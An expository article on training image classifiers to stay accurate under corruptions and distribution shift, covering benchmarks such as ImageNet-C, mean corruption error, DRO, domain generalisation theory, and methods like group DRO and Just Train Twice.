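# Robust training with and without knowledge of the corruption type

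## Distribution shift, corruptions and robust training

Robust training aims to produce machine learning models that stay accurate when their inputs differ from their training examples. Researchers usually study image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train a classifier on labelled pictures, but users may then give it pictures that are darker, blurred, or taken through a dirty lens or in falling snow, and its accuracy often drops. Sometimes the developers know what kind of corruption to expect and can prepare the model for it. Much of the research is about how much this knowledge helps and what training can achieve without it.

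In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) assembled more than two million cropped pictures of 14 kinds of traffic sign, some from video of Belgian streets and some from a game engine. They used visual-effects software to add snow, rain, haze, blur, lens dirt and other degradations, each at five levels. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) used these pictures to train a network in the ordinary way on clear signs and on signs in light snow (level 2). The network classified 86.5% of signs correctly at snow level 3, 74.8% at level 4 and 60.9% at level 5, a full blizzard. Accuracy fell by about 26 points between levels 3 and 5 even though the network had trained on labelled examples of snow.

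A figure like that describes single images, but a vehicle can use successive video frames. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* describes a 2026 system that tracks each sign across frames. It missed 0.27% of signs in heavy snow, compared with 0.52% in clear weather. Its developers attribute this to slower driving, which gives the tracker more frames per sign. For recognition itself, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists bad weather, motion blur, low resolution and glare as a persistent challenge.

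### Distributions and how they shift

In this setting, a distribution assigns a probability to every pair of picture $x$ and label $y$. The model learns from examples drawn from the training distribution $p_s(x,y)$ and is later evaluated or used on examples drawn from the test distribution $p_t(x,y)$. Distribution shift means that these two distributions differ.

They can differ in several ways, and Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, distinguish three. Under label shift the labels change in frequency, as when a car leaves the city and meets fewer stop signs. Under concept shift the relation between picture and label changes, as when a country gives an old sign a new meaning. Covariate shift concerns the pictures alone. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions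 by covariate shift adaptation*, define it by splitting each distribution into two factors, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and requiring that

$$p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad p_s(x) \neq p_t(x).$$

Snow roughly fits the definition. Pictures full of white flecks become common, and a stop sign behind the flecks is still a stop sign.

A corruption is a change to an input, such as noise, blur or fog, that leaves its correct label unchanged. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) distinguishes corruptions, which don't target a particular network, from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a network fail. Similar corruption types form a corruption family. The strength of a corruption is called its severity and is usually rated from 1 (mild) to 5 (extreme).

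The assumption that corruption leaves the label unchanged holds less well when the corruption is extreme. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image representations, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Temel and colleagues acknowledge that a video-coding error can displace a sign so far that a person could not recognise it in the cropped image. In such cases the recorded label is still correct, but the image no longer contains the evidence for it. Strictly speaking, $p(y \mid x)$ has then changed as well, since an almost white square could show any sign, and no training method can restore the missing information.

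### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most measurements in this field use two sets of corrupted images, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) published in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruption types at five severities to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The validation images are not part of the training set. This makes 75 corrupted versions of each photograph and, by the count in *WISE-ATTA* (2026), 3,750,000 images in all. CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 types to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, as *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes. Every corrupted image has a clean original, so a difference in accuracy between the corrupted and clean sets comes from the corruption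 alone.

The 15 test corruptions fall into four families, each with one extra type for validation (choosing a method's settings before the test).

| Family | Test corruptions and where they arise | Extra validation type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (low light), shot (the discrete nature of light), impulse (bit errors) | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (fast camera), zoom (camera moving towards the object) | Gaussian blur |
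| Weather | Snow, frost (ice on the lens), fog, brightness (daylight) | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic (local stretching), pixelation (enlarging a small image), JPEG compression | Saturation |

The boundaries between corruption categories are partly a convention. The original paper classes brightness as a weather corruption, while the survey by Wang and colleagues classes it as digital. Severity levels also do not match across corruption types. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly harms CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, from severity 3, while shot noise does so only from severity 4. ImageNet-C stores its pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise has slight JPEG damage too.

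Hendrycks and Dietterich define the quantity they want to estimate as an average. For a classifier $f$, a set of corruptions $C$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of clean examples, corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

the probability of a correct answer after a corruption drawn from $C$. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, is the accuracy that remains under the worst small change an attacker can find. A network may do well on one measure and badly on the other.

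Under the benchmark's rules, researchers may train on ImageNet and other data, crop and mirror pictures, and add distortions of their own, such as uniform noise, but they may not train on the 15 test corruptions. Anyone who does should say so. A corruption type that appears in testing but not in training is called a held-out corruption. The benchmark provides four validation types so that researchers can tune a method without using the test corruptions, and Schneider and colleagues used them to set the one adjustable number in their method. In the standard evaluation, the model must classify each picture separately and may not adapt to a batch of pictures that share a corruption.

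### Mean corruption error

The usual summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of pictures that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for $c$ adds these shares over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick. The mCE is the average over the 15 types:

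$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c .$$

Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction.

Suppose there were only two corruptions, fog and brightness, with these invented error rates averaged over severities: AlexNet gets 80% of the fog pictures and 50% of the brightness pictures wrong, while a newer model gets 60% and 20% wrong. The newer model's corruption errors are 60/80 = 75% and 20/50 = 40%, so its mCE is 57.5%, although its plain average error is 40%. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps hard corruptions from dominating the score. It also makes a ten-point improvement count for more on brightness, where AlexNet already did fairly well, than on fog.

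ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network that many later papers use as their reference. In the 2019 measurements, it had a corruption error of 66% on fog and 89% on glass blur, and an mCE of 76.7% over all 15 types. Schneider and colleagues report that the same network classifies 39.2% of ImageNet-C pictures correctly, so its error rate on them is about 61%, which is different from its mCE. Its error rate on clean pictures is about 24%.

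A model can also lower its mCE just by classifying clean images better. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, to compare how much corruption raises each network's error. ResNet-50 scored 105.0% on it, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that several years of better architectures had improved accuracy but barely changed corruption robustness itself. The mCE is still standard. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports it for ImageNet-C and for two newer sets, one with ten further corruptions and one with twelve that account for the scene's three-dimensional layout.

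### Four training objectives

Training a network means searching for parameters $\theta$ that make some quantity small. This quantity is based on a loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$, which grows as the network's output for image $x$ gets further from the correct label $y$. Four such quantities recur in the robustness literature.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

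$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The average loss over the training examples estimates the average loss over the training distribution. If the test distribution is the same, a low value is good evidence of low error in use. Since the formula includes no other distribution, a low value does not guarantee low error on snowy images if the training examples contained no snow.

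Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the examples and keeps their labels. With $A$ for the collection of transformations $t$ from which the training program draws at random, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim A}\big[\ell(\theta; t(x_i), y_i)\big].$$

In practice, the training program draws a few transformations per image. One version by Robey and colleagues uses a fixed number of randomly transformed copies and adds a separately weighted loss on the original image, so that the network also performs well on uncorrupted images.

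Adversarial training replaces the random change with the most harmful one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work adopted:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted alterations, typically all those that change no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum is an attack on the network. The training program approximates it by repeatedly shifting every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, moving the alteration back inside $S$ whenever it has left $S$. It then updates $\theta$ on the altered picture. If the loss is small for every alteration in $S$, no permitted attack can succeed. This guarantee does not cover alterations outside $S$, such as snowfall, which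 changes many pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks for the worst distribution instead of the worst change to each picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the test distributions that the designer wants to guard against. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) note in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a very wide set protects against many shifts but can make the model needlessly pessimistic, because training also covers distributions that will never occur. Their method, group DRO, divides the training data into known groups and lets $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of them. The worst mixture puts all its weight on a single group, so the objective reduces to the highest average loss in any group. For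 traffic signs, the groups might be clear weather, rain and snow, and training would concentrate on whichever had the highest average loss at the time.

Group DRO may not improve on ERM when a large network can fit the training pictures almost perfectly, because the loss is then near zero in every group and there is almost nothing left to reduce. On a collection of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues found that both methods had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of test pictures. Accuracy on that group differed only when they added a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which kept the network from fitting every training picture. It was then 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO.

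### Why the test corruptions stay out of training

Augmentation, adversarial training and DRO all require the designer to choose a set beforehand, whether $A$, $S$ or $\mathcal{Q}$. A designer who knows that the test will consist of snow can include snow in that set. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that when the corruption is known, one can trivially adapt to the test distribution by applying that corruption to the training images. This is fine if snow is the only danger. But the test score was meant to estimate how well a model handles corruptions its designers did not foresee, and the 15 corruptions were only a sample of these. After training on them, the score measures how well the model has learned those 15.

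Whether the corruption type is known during training matters because robustness to one corruption may not carry over to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich doubted that it would, citing earlier experiments in which networks tuned on one type of blur failed to generalize to other types. They therefore warned that training directly on the test corruptions would lead researchers to overestimate robustness.

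Excluding a corruption from the training augmentations may not prevent a network from training on something similar. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues trained networks with various augmentations, none of which was motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric augmentations helped considerably, but colour augmentations did not help. The researchers suggest this is because the training procedure overlays several shifted copies of a picture, and the result looks much like a blur.

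Very large training sets may already contain the kinds of corruption used for testing. ImageNet contains mostly clean photographs, so in 2019 noise and blur were new to networks trained only on ImageNet. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, and readily found pictures resembling all four ImageNet-C families. A network trained on such data may score well on ImageNet-C because it can handle unfamiliar corruptions, or only because it has seen similar ones before. To distinguish these explanations, they built six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, including mosaics of smaller pictures and bent vertical strips. Models with similarly high scores on a comparable version of ImageNet-C had widely differing scores on the new set. The best models still matched or beat the best human participants,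 so familiarity doesn't explain all the progress since 2019. Like ImageNet-C, the new set is a valid test only for models that haven't been trained on its distortions. Fine-tuning one network on the exact distortions raised its accuracy on mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6%, and Li and colleagues ask that nobody train on them except for analysis.

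## What it can mean to know the corruption

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a network on the same mosaics that made up the test, so they knew about as much about the corruption as anyone can. Developers usually know less: they may expect one of several types without knowing which, have damaged pictures that nobody has sorted, or have no idea what corruption to expect. Papers contrast "knowing" with "not knowing" the corruption in all of these situations, so two figures for the value of knowledge may measure different things.

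### Four states of knowledge

| State | What the developer has | With traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Known type | A program that produces the corruption, or samples of it | Snow is the expected danger, and software can add snow to any labelled picture |
| Known list | Several possible types, but not which one will occur | The camera may meet snow, fog or lens dirt |
| Unmarked examples | Corrupted pictures in the training data, with no note of which they are | Street video from a whole year, without weather records |
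| Absent type | No training example of the corruption | A dust storm, after training in a country that has none |

Simulating a known corruption type on labeled images produces labeled training data, because each corrupted copy keeps the label of its original. But the severity may still be unknown, and it can affect accuracy. A network that Robey and colleagues trained on images of light snow still did badly on images of a blizzard.

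A developer who has a list of the possible corruption types can train on all of them, but a single model must then handle every type. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, point out that developers typically don't know which type of corruption affects their data, and that a model designed for one type risks doing considerably worse on another. They consider two types: small changes to every input, and drastic changes, such as wrong labels, to a small share of the training set. Their argument also applies to noise and fog, but their measurements can't be generalized to those types.

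The terms "distribution-aware" and "distribution-agnostic" can mislead. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization*, use them for two versions of a problem. In both, each training set contains one corruption type at several severities. In the aware version every image is labeled with its severity, and in the agnostic version these labels are missing. Comparing the two would therefore show how much the severity labels help. Much other work, including the mosaic experiment, compares a corruption type that is in the training data with one that is absent from it, and that difference can be far larger.

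### Domain adaptation and domain generalisation

Researchers in two older fields study similar problems under other names. They call a joint distribution of inputs and labels a domain, so clear-weather pictures could form one domain and foggy pictures another. The training domains are the sources and the test domain is the target.

In domain adaptation, the developer has labelled examples from the source domain and, usually, unlabelled examples from the target domain. This is a weaker form of knowing the corruption type. Real snowy pictures without labels show the developer how snow changes a picture, but not which sign each one contains.

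Domain generalisation uses labelled examples from several domains to train a model for a new one. An example is training on noise and blur and then testing on fog, which is the absent type. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain generalisation from domain adaptation by its goal. Domain adaptation minimises the error on one fixed target, while domain generalisation minimises the expected error on a new domain drawn at random.

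Test-time adaptation, as *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) defines it, uses no target examples during training but adjusts the model to target inputs once they arrive. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) therefore places it between domain adaptation and domain generalisation. Domain generalisation originally also let the model use a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, but most later work requires the model to classify each input separately.

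### The aware-agnostic gap

For a corruption $c$, let $p_c$ be the distribution of corrupted test pictures and their labels. The risk of a model $f$ is its probability of a wrong answer, $R_c(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim p_c}(f(x) \neq y)$. The aware-agnostic gap is

$$G_c = R_c(f_{\text{agnostic}}) - R_c(f_{\text{aware}}),$$

which equals the accuracy of the model trained with the knowledge minus the accuracy of the model trained without it. Both models face the same test distribution. They should also share their architecture, clean training data and training time, or the gap will include the effect of those too. And a gap means little until one says what the agnostic model lacked: the marks, the samples or the type itself.

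Two other differences are easy to confuse with it. The drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted pictures compares one model on two distributions, and equals $R_c(f) - R_0(f)$, where $R_0$ is the risk on clean pictures. The increase in clean risk from specialising is $R_0(f_{\text{aware}}) - R_0(f_{\text{agnostic}})$, which compares two models on clean pictures.

### A worked example with two features

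Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The model receives two features, $x_1 = y + n_1$ and $x_2 = y + n_2$, like the readings of two imperfect sensors. The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Corruption A raises the variance of $n_1$ to 9, and corruption B does the same to $n_2$.

A linear rule answers with the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. It is right when $y(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ is positive. That quantity is normal with mean $w_1 + w_2$ and variance $w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2$, where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the two noise variances, so

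$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. For known variances, the log-odds that $y = +1$ are $2(x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2)$. The best possible rule therefore weights each feature by one over its noise variance. On clean data the weights are equal, under A they are in the ratio 1 to 9, and under B they are 9 to 1.

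| Weights | Clean | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92.1% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| 1 to 9 (best for A) | 86.5% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| 9 to 1 (best for B) | 86.5% | 64.4% | 85.4% |

Under A, for instance, equal weights give $\Phi(2/\sqrt{10})$, the weights for A give $\Phi(10/\sqrt{90})$, and the weights for B give $\Phi(10/\sqrt{730})$.

If the agnostic model uses equal weights, the gap under A is 11.8 points. The equal-weight rule's accuracy drops by 18.5 points from clean data to A. This drop consists of the 11.8-point gap and 6.7 points that are unavoidable, because even the best rule for A is that much less accurate on A than the best rule for clean data is on clean data. The rule for A drops by only 1.1 points, partly because specialising lowers its accuracy on clean data by 5.6 points. Preparing for the wrong corruption is worse than not preparing, since a developer who trains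 for B and meets A gets 64.4%, which is 9.2 points below the equal-weight rule.

Neither corruption changes the label, but the best prediction for a given input can change. For the input $(3, -1)$, the probability that $y = +1$ is about 98% on clean data but about 21% under A, because the large first feature has become weak evidence. So $p(y \mid x)$ differs between clean data and A, and the example is not a pure covariate shift.

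### Hedging between corruptions

Suppose that the developer knows the list, A and B, and wants a single linear rule whose worse accuracy is as high as possible. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so let $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. (If the weights sum to zero or less, the rule is right at most half the time.) The accuracy under each corruption then depends only on the noise variance of the weighted sum, which is $9w_1^2 + w_2^2$ under A and $w_1^2 + 9w_2^2$ under B. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so

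$$\max(9w_1^2 + w_2^2,\; w_1^2 + 9w_2^2) \;\ge\; 5(w_1^2 + w_2^2) \;\ge\; \tfrac{5}{2}.$$

Equal weights reach 5/2 under both corruptions, and no other weights do. A developer who did not know about A or B would find the same rule from clean data alone, but only because the example is symmetric.

The equal-weight rule has the best worst-case accuracy of any linear rule, but not the best average accuracy. If A and B are equally likely, weights in the ratio 1 to 5 have a higher average accuracy, 75.2%, but do badly whenever B occurs. A non-linear rule can improve on both. The best rule for an even mixture of A and B outputs $-1$ for the input $(3, -1)$, since a first feature as large as 3 suggests that A has occurred. By symmetry, this rule is equally accurate under A and B. Its average accuracy is at least that of the best linear rule, so it achieves at least 75.2% under each.

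A and B are equally hard, so they don't illustrate a choice that matters when corruptions differ in difficulty. Suppose instead that the list contains A and a heavier corruption C, which raises both variances to 9. No rule gets more than 68.1% right under C, and equal weights achieve this. A developer who minimises the worst risk, as DRO does, will choose equal weights and get 73.6% right under A. Weights of 1 to 3 would give 66.3% under C, which is 1.8 points lower, but 82.7% under A, which is 9.1 points higher.

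Choosing the model with the smallest worst-case regret, known as minimax regret, leads towards this second kind of rule. A model's regret on a distribution is its risk minus the lowest risk that any model in the class could reach there, which is the aware-agnostic gap measured against an ideal aware model. In experiments, the aware model learns from limited data and falls short of the ideal, so the measured gap can be smaller than the regret, or even negative.

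*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows how much the two criteria can differ. In its example, the task is to estimate a mean under squared loss, and the answer must be either 0.3 or 0.6. One distribution always yields 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that yields 0 or 1. The coin's randomness adds 0.25 to the risk of either answer. The minimax-risk answer is 0.6, because its worst risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. The minimax-regret answer is 0.3, because its worst regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

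They also give a case that favours minimax risk, so neither criterion is right for every purpose. One model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and another has slightly over 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. A third model, which nobody would choose, has zero risk on the first distribution and always fails on the second. Including it raises the regret of the other two models to about 0.5 on the first distribution. Minimax regret then favours the first model because its risk there is slightly lower, despite its risk of 0.9 on the second distribution.

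The guarantee for minimax regret requires the designer to specify the possible test distributions, each of which must be a reweighting of the training distribution that makes no example more than $B$ times as likely as in training. With a bounded, smooth enough loss and $n$ training examples, the worst-case regret then exceeds its lowest achievable value by an amount of order $B/\sqrt{n}$. Reweighting cannot produce inputs that had zero probability in training, so the guarantee covers unmarked examples and lists of corruptions that the developer has trained on, but not a corruption type absent from training.

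### What unlabelled test inputs can reveal

In the two-feature example, a batch of unlabeled test inputs can replace knowledge of the corruption type. Since $y^2 = 1$ and the noise has mean zero, the average of $x_1^2$ is $1 + \sigma_1^2$, whatever the labels are. Under A, the averages of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ in a large batch are close to 10 and 2. Subtracting 1 from each gives the variances 9 and 1, hence weights in the ratio 1 to 9 and an accuracy of 85.4%, so the gap disappears.

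The batch doesn't need to be huge. With 100 inputs, the two estimates are typically off by about 1.4 and 0.25. Even if the first is too low and the second too high by those amounts, the resulting rule is still 85.2% accurate. The calculation relies on the developer knowing that corruption changes only the variances. Methods that adapt real networks at test time need a comparable assumption.

*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) states the general condition. If the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ determines the relation $p(y \mid x)$, then the best rule that sees both the input and $p(x)$ does as well on almost every test distribution as a rule designed for that distribution. The paper's motivating case is blood analysis, where measurements differ from patient to patient. A specialist separates one cell type from the rest by looking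 at a plot of the patient's unlabelled cells, which works only if the plot has enough information to place the boundary.

Sometimes outside information is worth nothing because the input already contains it. Zhu and colleagues compare the lowest possible risks of a pooled rule that sees only $x$, an informed rule that also sees some description $m$ of the domain, and a rule that knows the domain completely. These risks can only fall or stay equal as information is added. The benefit of the description lies between two bounds:

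$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(x,m)\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{disagree}}\big] \;\le\; R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{informed}} \;\le\; P(\text{disagree}).$$

Here "disagree" means that the pooled and informed rules give different answers, and $\gamma$ is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely. Knowing the domain therefore helps when it changes answers that the informed rule is confident about. The benefit is zero if one rule is optimal in every domain. This happens, for example, when no input can occur in two domains, because the domain can then be determined from the input.

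In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of extra information about the input ranged from large to almost none. People often disagreed when rating the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale, and adding the rater's demographic profile to the input raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. For pictures in four styles, from photographs to sketches, adding a short description of the style raised a small CLIP model's accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4% and left a large one's at 98.6%. Image corruptions are probably closer to the picture styles, since heavy fog is visible in the picture. But the theory compares ideal rules, and a network that has never trained on fog may lack the right rule for foggy pictures even when the fog is obvious.

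### The limits of learning without assumptions

Unlabelled inputs do not always determine the right answer. In the two-feature example, suppose one fault reverses the first sensor, so that $x_1 = -y + n_1$, and another reverses the second sensor instead. Under either fault, the inputs cluster around $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ in equal numbers. The two unlabelled distributions are identical, so a larger batch would not help distinguish the faults, and the best rule for one fault gives the wrong answers for the other.

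Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general result of this kind. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and must do nearly as well on the target as the best rule in a fixed class $H$. They start from an earlier bound, which holds for every rule $h$ in the class:

$$|\text{err}_t(h) - \text{err}_s(h)| \;\le\; \lambda + d.$$

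The left side contains the target and source errors. On the right, $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in $H$ achieves, and $d$ measures how differently the two input distributions weight the regions where rules in $H$ disagree. When $\lambda$ and $d$ are both small, ordinary training on the source is enough.

The theorems show that neither condition can be dropped, even if the learner may assume covariate shift. One proof uses a fine grid on a line. The source consists of the odd grid points, all labelled 0, and the target consists of the even points. Rules that cut the line at a threshold can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs, so $d$ is tiny. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds either way, because no point belongs to both sets, and the learner receives the same data in both cases. Its errors in the two cases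 add up to 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The other proof keeps $\lambda$ small and lets $d$ be large.

The theorems show that covariate shift alone is not enough to guarantee success, but they do not predict failure on snow, since nobody expects street signs to alternate like this. For corruptions, a small $\lambda$ is often plausible, since people can read both clean and foggy signs with the same skills. A small $d$ is less plausible, because a large network can probably tell noisy pictures from clean ones easily. This makes $d$ large and the bound nearly useless, even where accuracy falls only a little.

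Ben-David and colleagues also warn about reweighting, which gives more influence to source examples that resemble the target inputs. They construct two tasks with the same labelled source data and the same target inputs, but with opposite target labels. Reweighting reduces the target error from 1 to nearly 0 in the first task and raises it from 0 to nearly 1 in the second. The second task violates covariate shift, but the learner cannot detect this. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under stronger assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the target.

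Without target examples, what a model learns in training may not apply at all to a new domain, for example when the training domains are identical and the new one is very different. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, therefore study a weaker guarantee. They assume that some rule in the class has error at most $\alpha$ on each of $k$ training domains, and they keep every rule with error at most $\beta$ on all of them, where $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. On any new domain, even one chosen by an adversary, the learned model must do nearly as well as the worst of the rules they keep. The guarantee is therefore useful in fog, for example, only if all of those rules work there.

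This guarantee requires a number of labelled examples roughly proportional to $k$ times the class's VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns its rules can fit. If surviving rules may fail on a small fixed share of the training domains, the factor $k$ disappears. Labelled examples from the new domain do not reduce the worst-case requirement until there are enough to learn from that domain alone.

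Stronger guarantees require an assumption about how future domains relate to past ones. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) assumes that training and test domains are drawn at random from the same pool and that some rule works acceptably on all of them. A finite number of training domains is then enough to learn a model whose error stays below a chosen level on nearly every new domain. For classes of finite VC dimension, that number is at most roughly proportional to the dimension. This goal is stricter than a low average error, because an average error of 25% could mean perfect accuracy on three quarters of the domains and total failure on the rest. The random-draw assumption is the weak point for corruptions, since fifteen simulated corruptions are not a random sample of what cameras will encounter.

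Other results restrict the form of the domains. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) derives a negative result for unrestricted domains and a positive one for domains in which the inputs of each class are normally distributed with the same covariance up to scale. The positive result does not cover corruptions A and B, because they stretch the noise in different directions. However, the paper's experiments suggest that generalisation is possible without the shared covariance. For linear classification, *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) shows that in many cases the training values of the features that reliably indicate the label must cover their test values. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) similarly assumes that the training domains together cover every value of the factors that cause the label.

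Another common assumption is that the new domain lies close to the training domains by some measure of distance. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) tested how well such a distance predicts accuracy on pictures in unseen styles and corrupted versions of them. Accuracy fell as distance in the network's internal representation grew, but one method's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% across domains at the same distance. The ranking of methods also changed from one unseen domain to another.

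## Corruptions present in the training data but not labelled

Training data may include snowy and foggy pictures without group labels, which record the group each picture belongs to, such as snow or severity 5. Researchers can isolate their value fairly well by training on the same pictures with and without the labels.

Most of the methods come from work on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold for most training examples but not in general. One common test is Waterbirds, in which photographed birds appear on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well in training by using the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Each combination of class and background, or of class and gender, is a group. The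 usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the network classifies worst.

### Group DRO with group labels

Group DRO minimises the highest average loss in any group. An obvious way to do this is to train on the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found that approach unstable. Their training program instead keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group. The weights start out equal, and the program repeats three steps:

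1. Pick a group $g$ at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Update the network to reduce this loss, with the size of the update proportional to $q_g$.

Suppose two groups have average losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta$ is 0.1. If each group has one turn, the weights move from 50% each to about 47.5% and 52.5%. After 20 turns each at the same losses, the weights would be about 12% and 88%. In practice, the harder group's loss falls as its weight grows, which slows the shift.

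Giving each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size is simpler than group DRO but still needs group labels. Fixed weights compensate for a group's size but not its difficulty, and they gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO.

Small groups also overfit more. In one network trained on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant, so that training would give small groups more weight. With this adjustment, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

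### Just Train Twice

Without group labels, the training program has to find the difficult examples some other way. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes of a first network. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs (passes through the training data), and collect the training examples it misclassifies.
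2. Train a new network on all the examples, but repeat each misclassified one $\lambda$ times per epoch.

The first stage must stop early, because a large network would eventually fit every example and leave no mistakes to collect. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first stage lasted between 40 and 60 epochs, and lower when it was shorter or longer.

The collected examples are a crude substitute for group labels. On Waterbirds, they included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the collection, though still about 16 times their share of the training data. The collection's mix of groups mattered more than the particular pictures. When Liu and colleagues replaced every collected picture with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

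Liu and colleagues also compared JTT with conditional value at risk (CVaR), an older form of DRO that minimises the average loss over the fixed share of examples with the highest current loss. CVaR needs no group labels either, but the examples it selects change throughout training. On Waterbirds, it sometimes selected only 20% of the worst group's pictures, while JTT consistently gave extra weight to nearly 90% of them. JTT did worse when Liu and colleagues updated its set of upweighted examples every 10 or 20 epochs.

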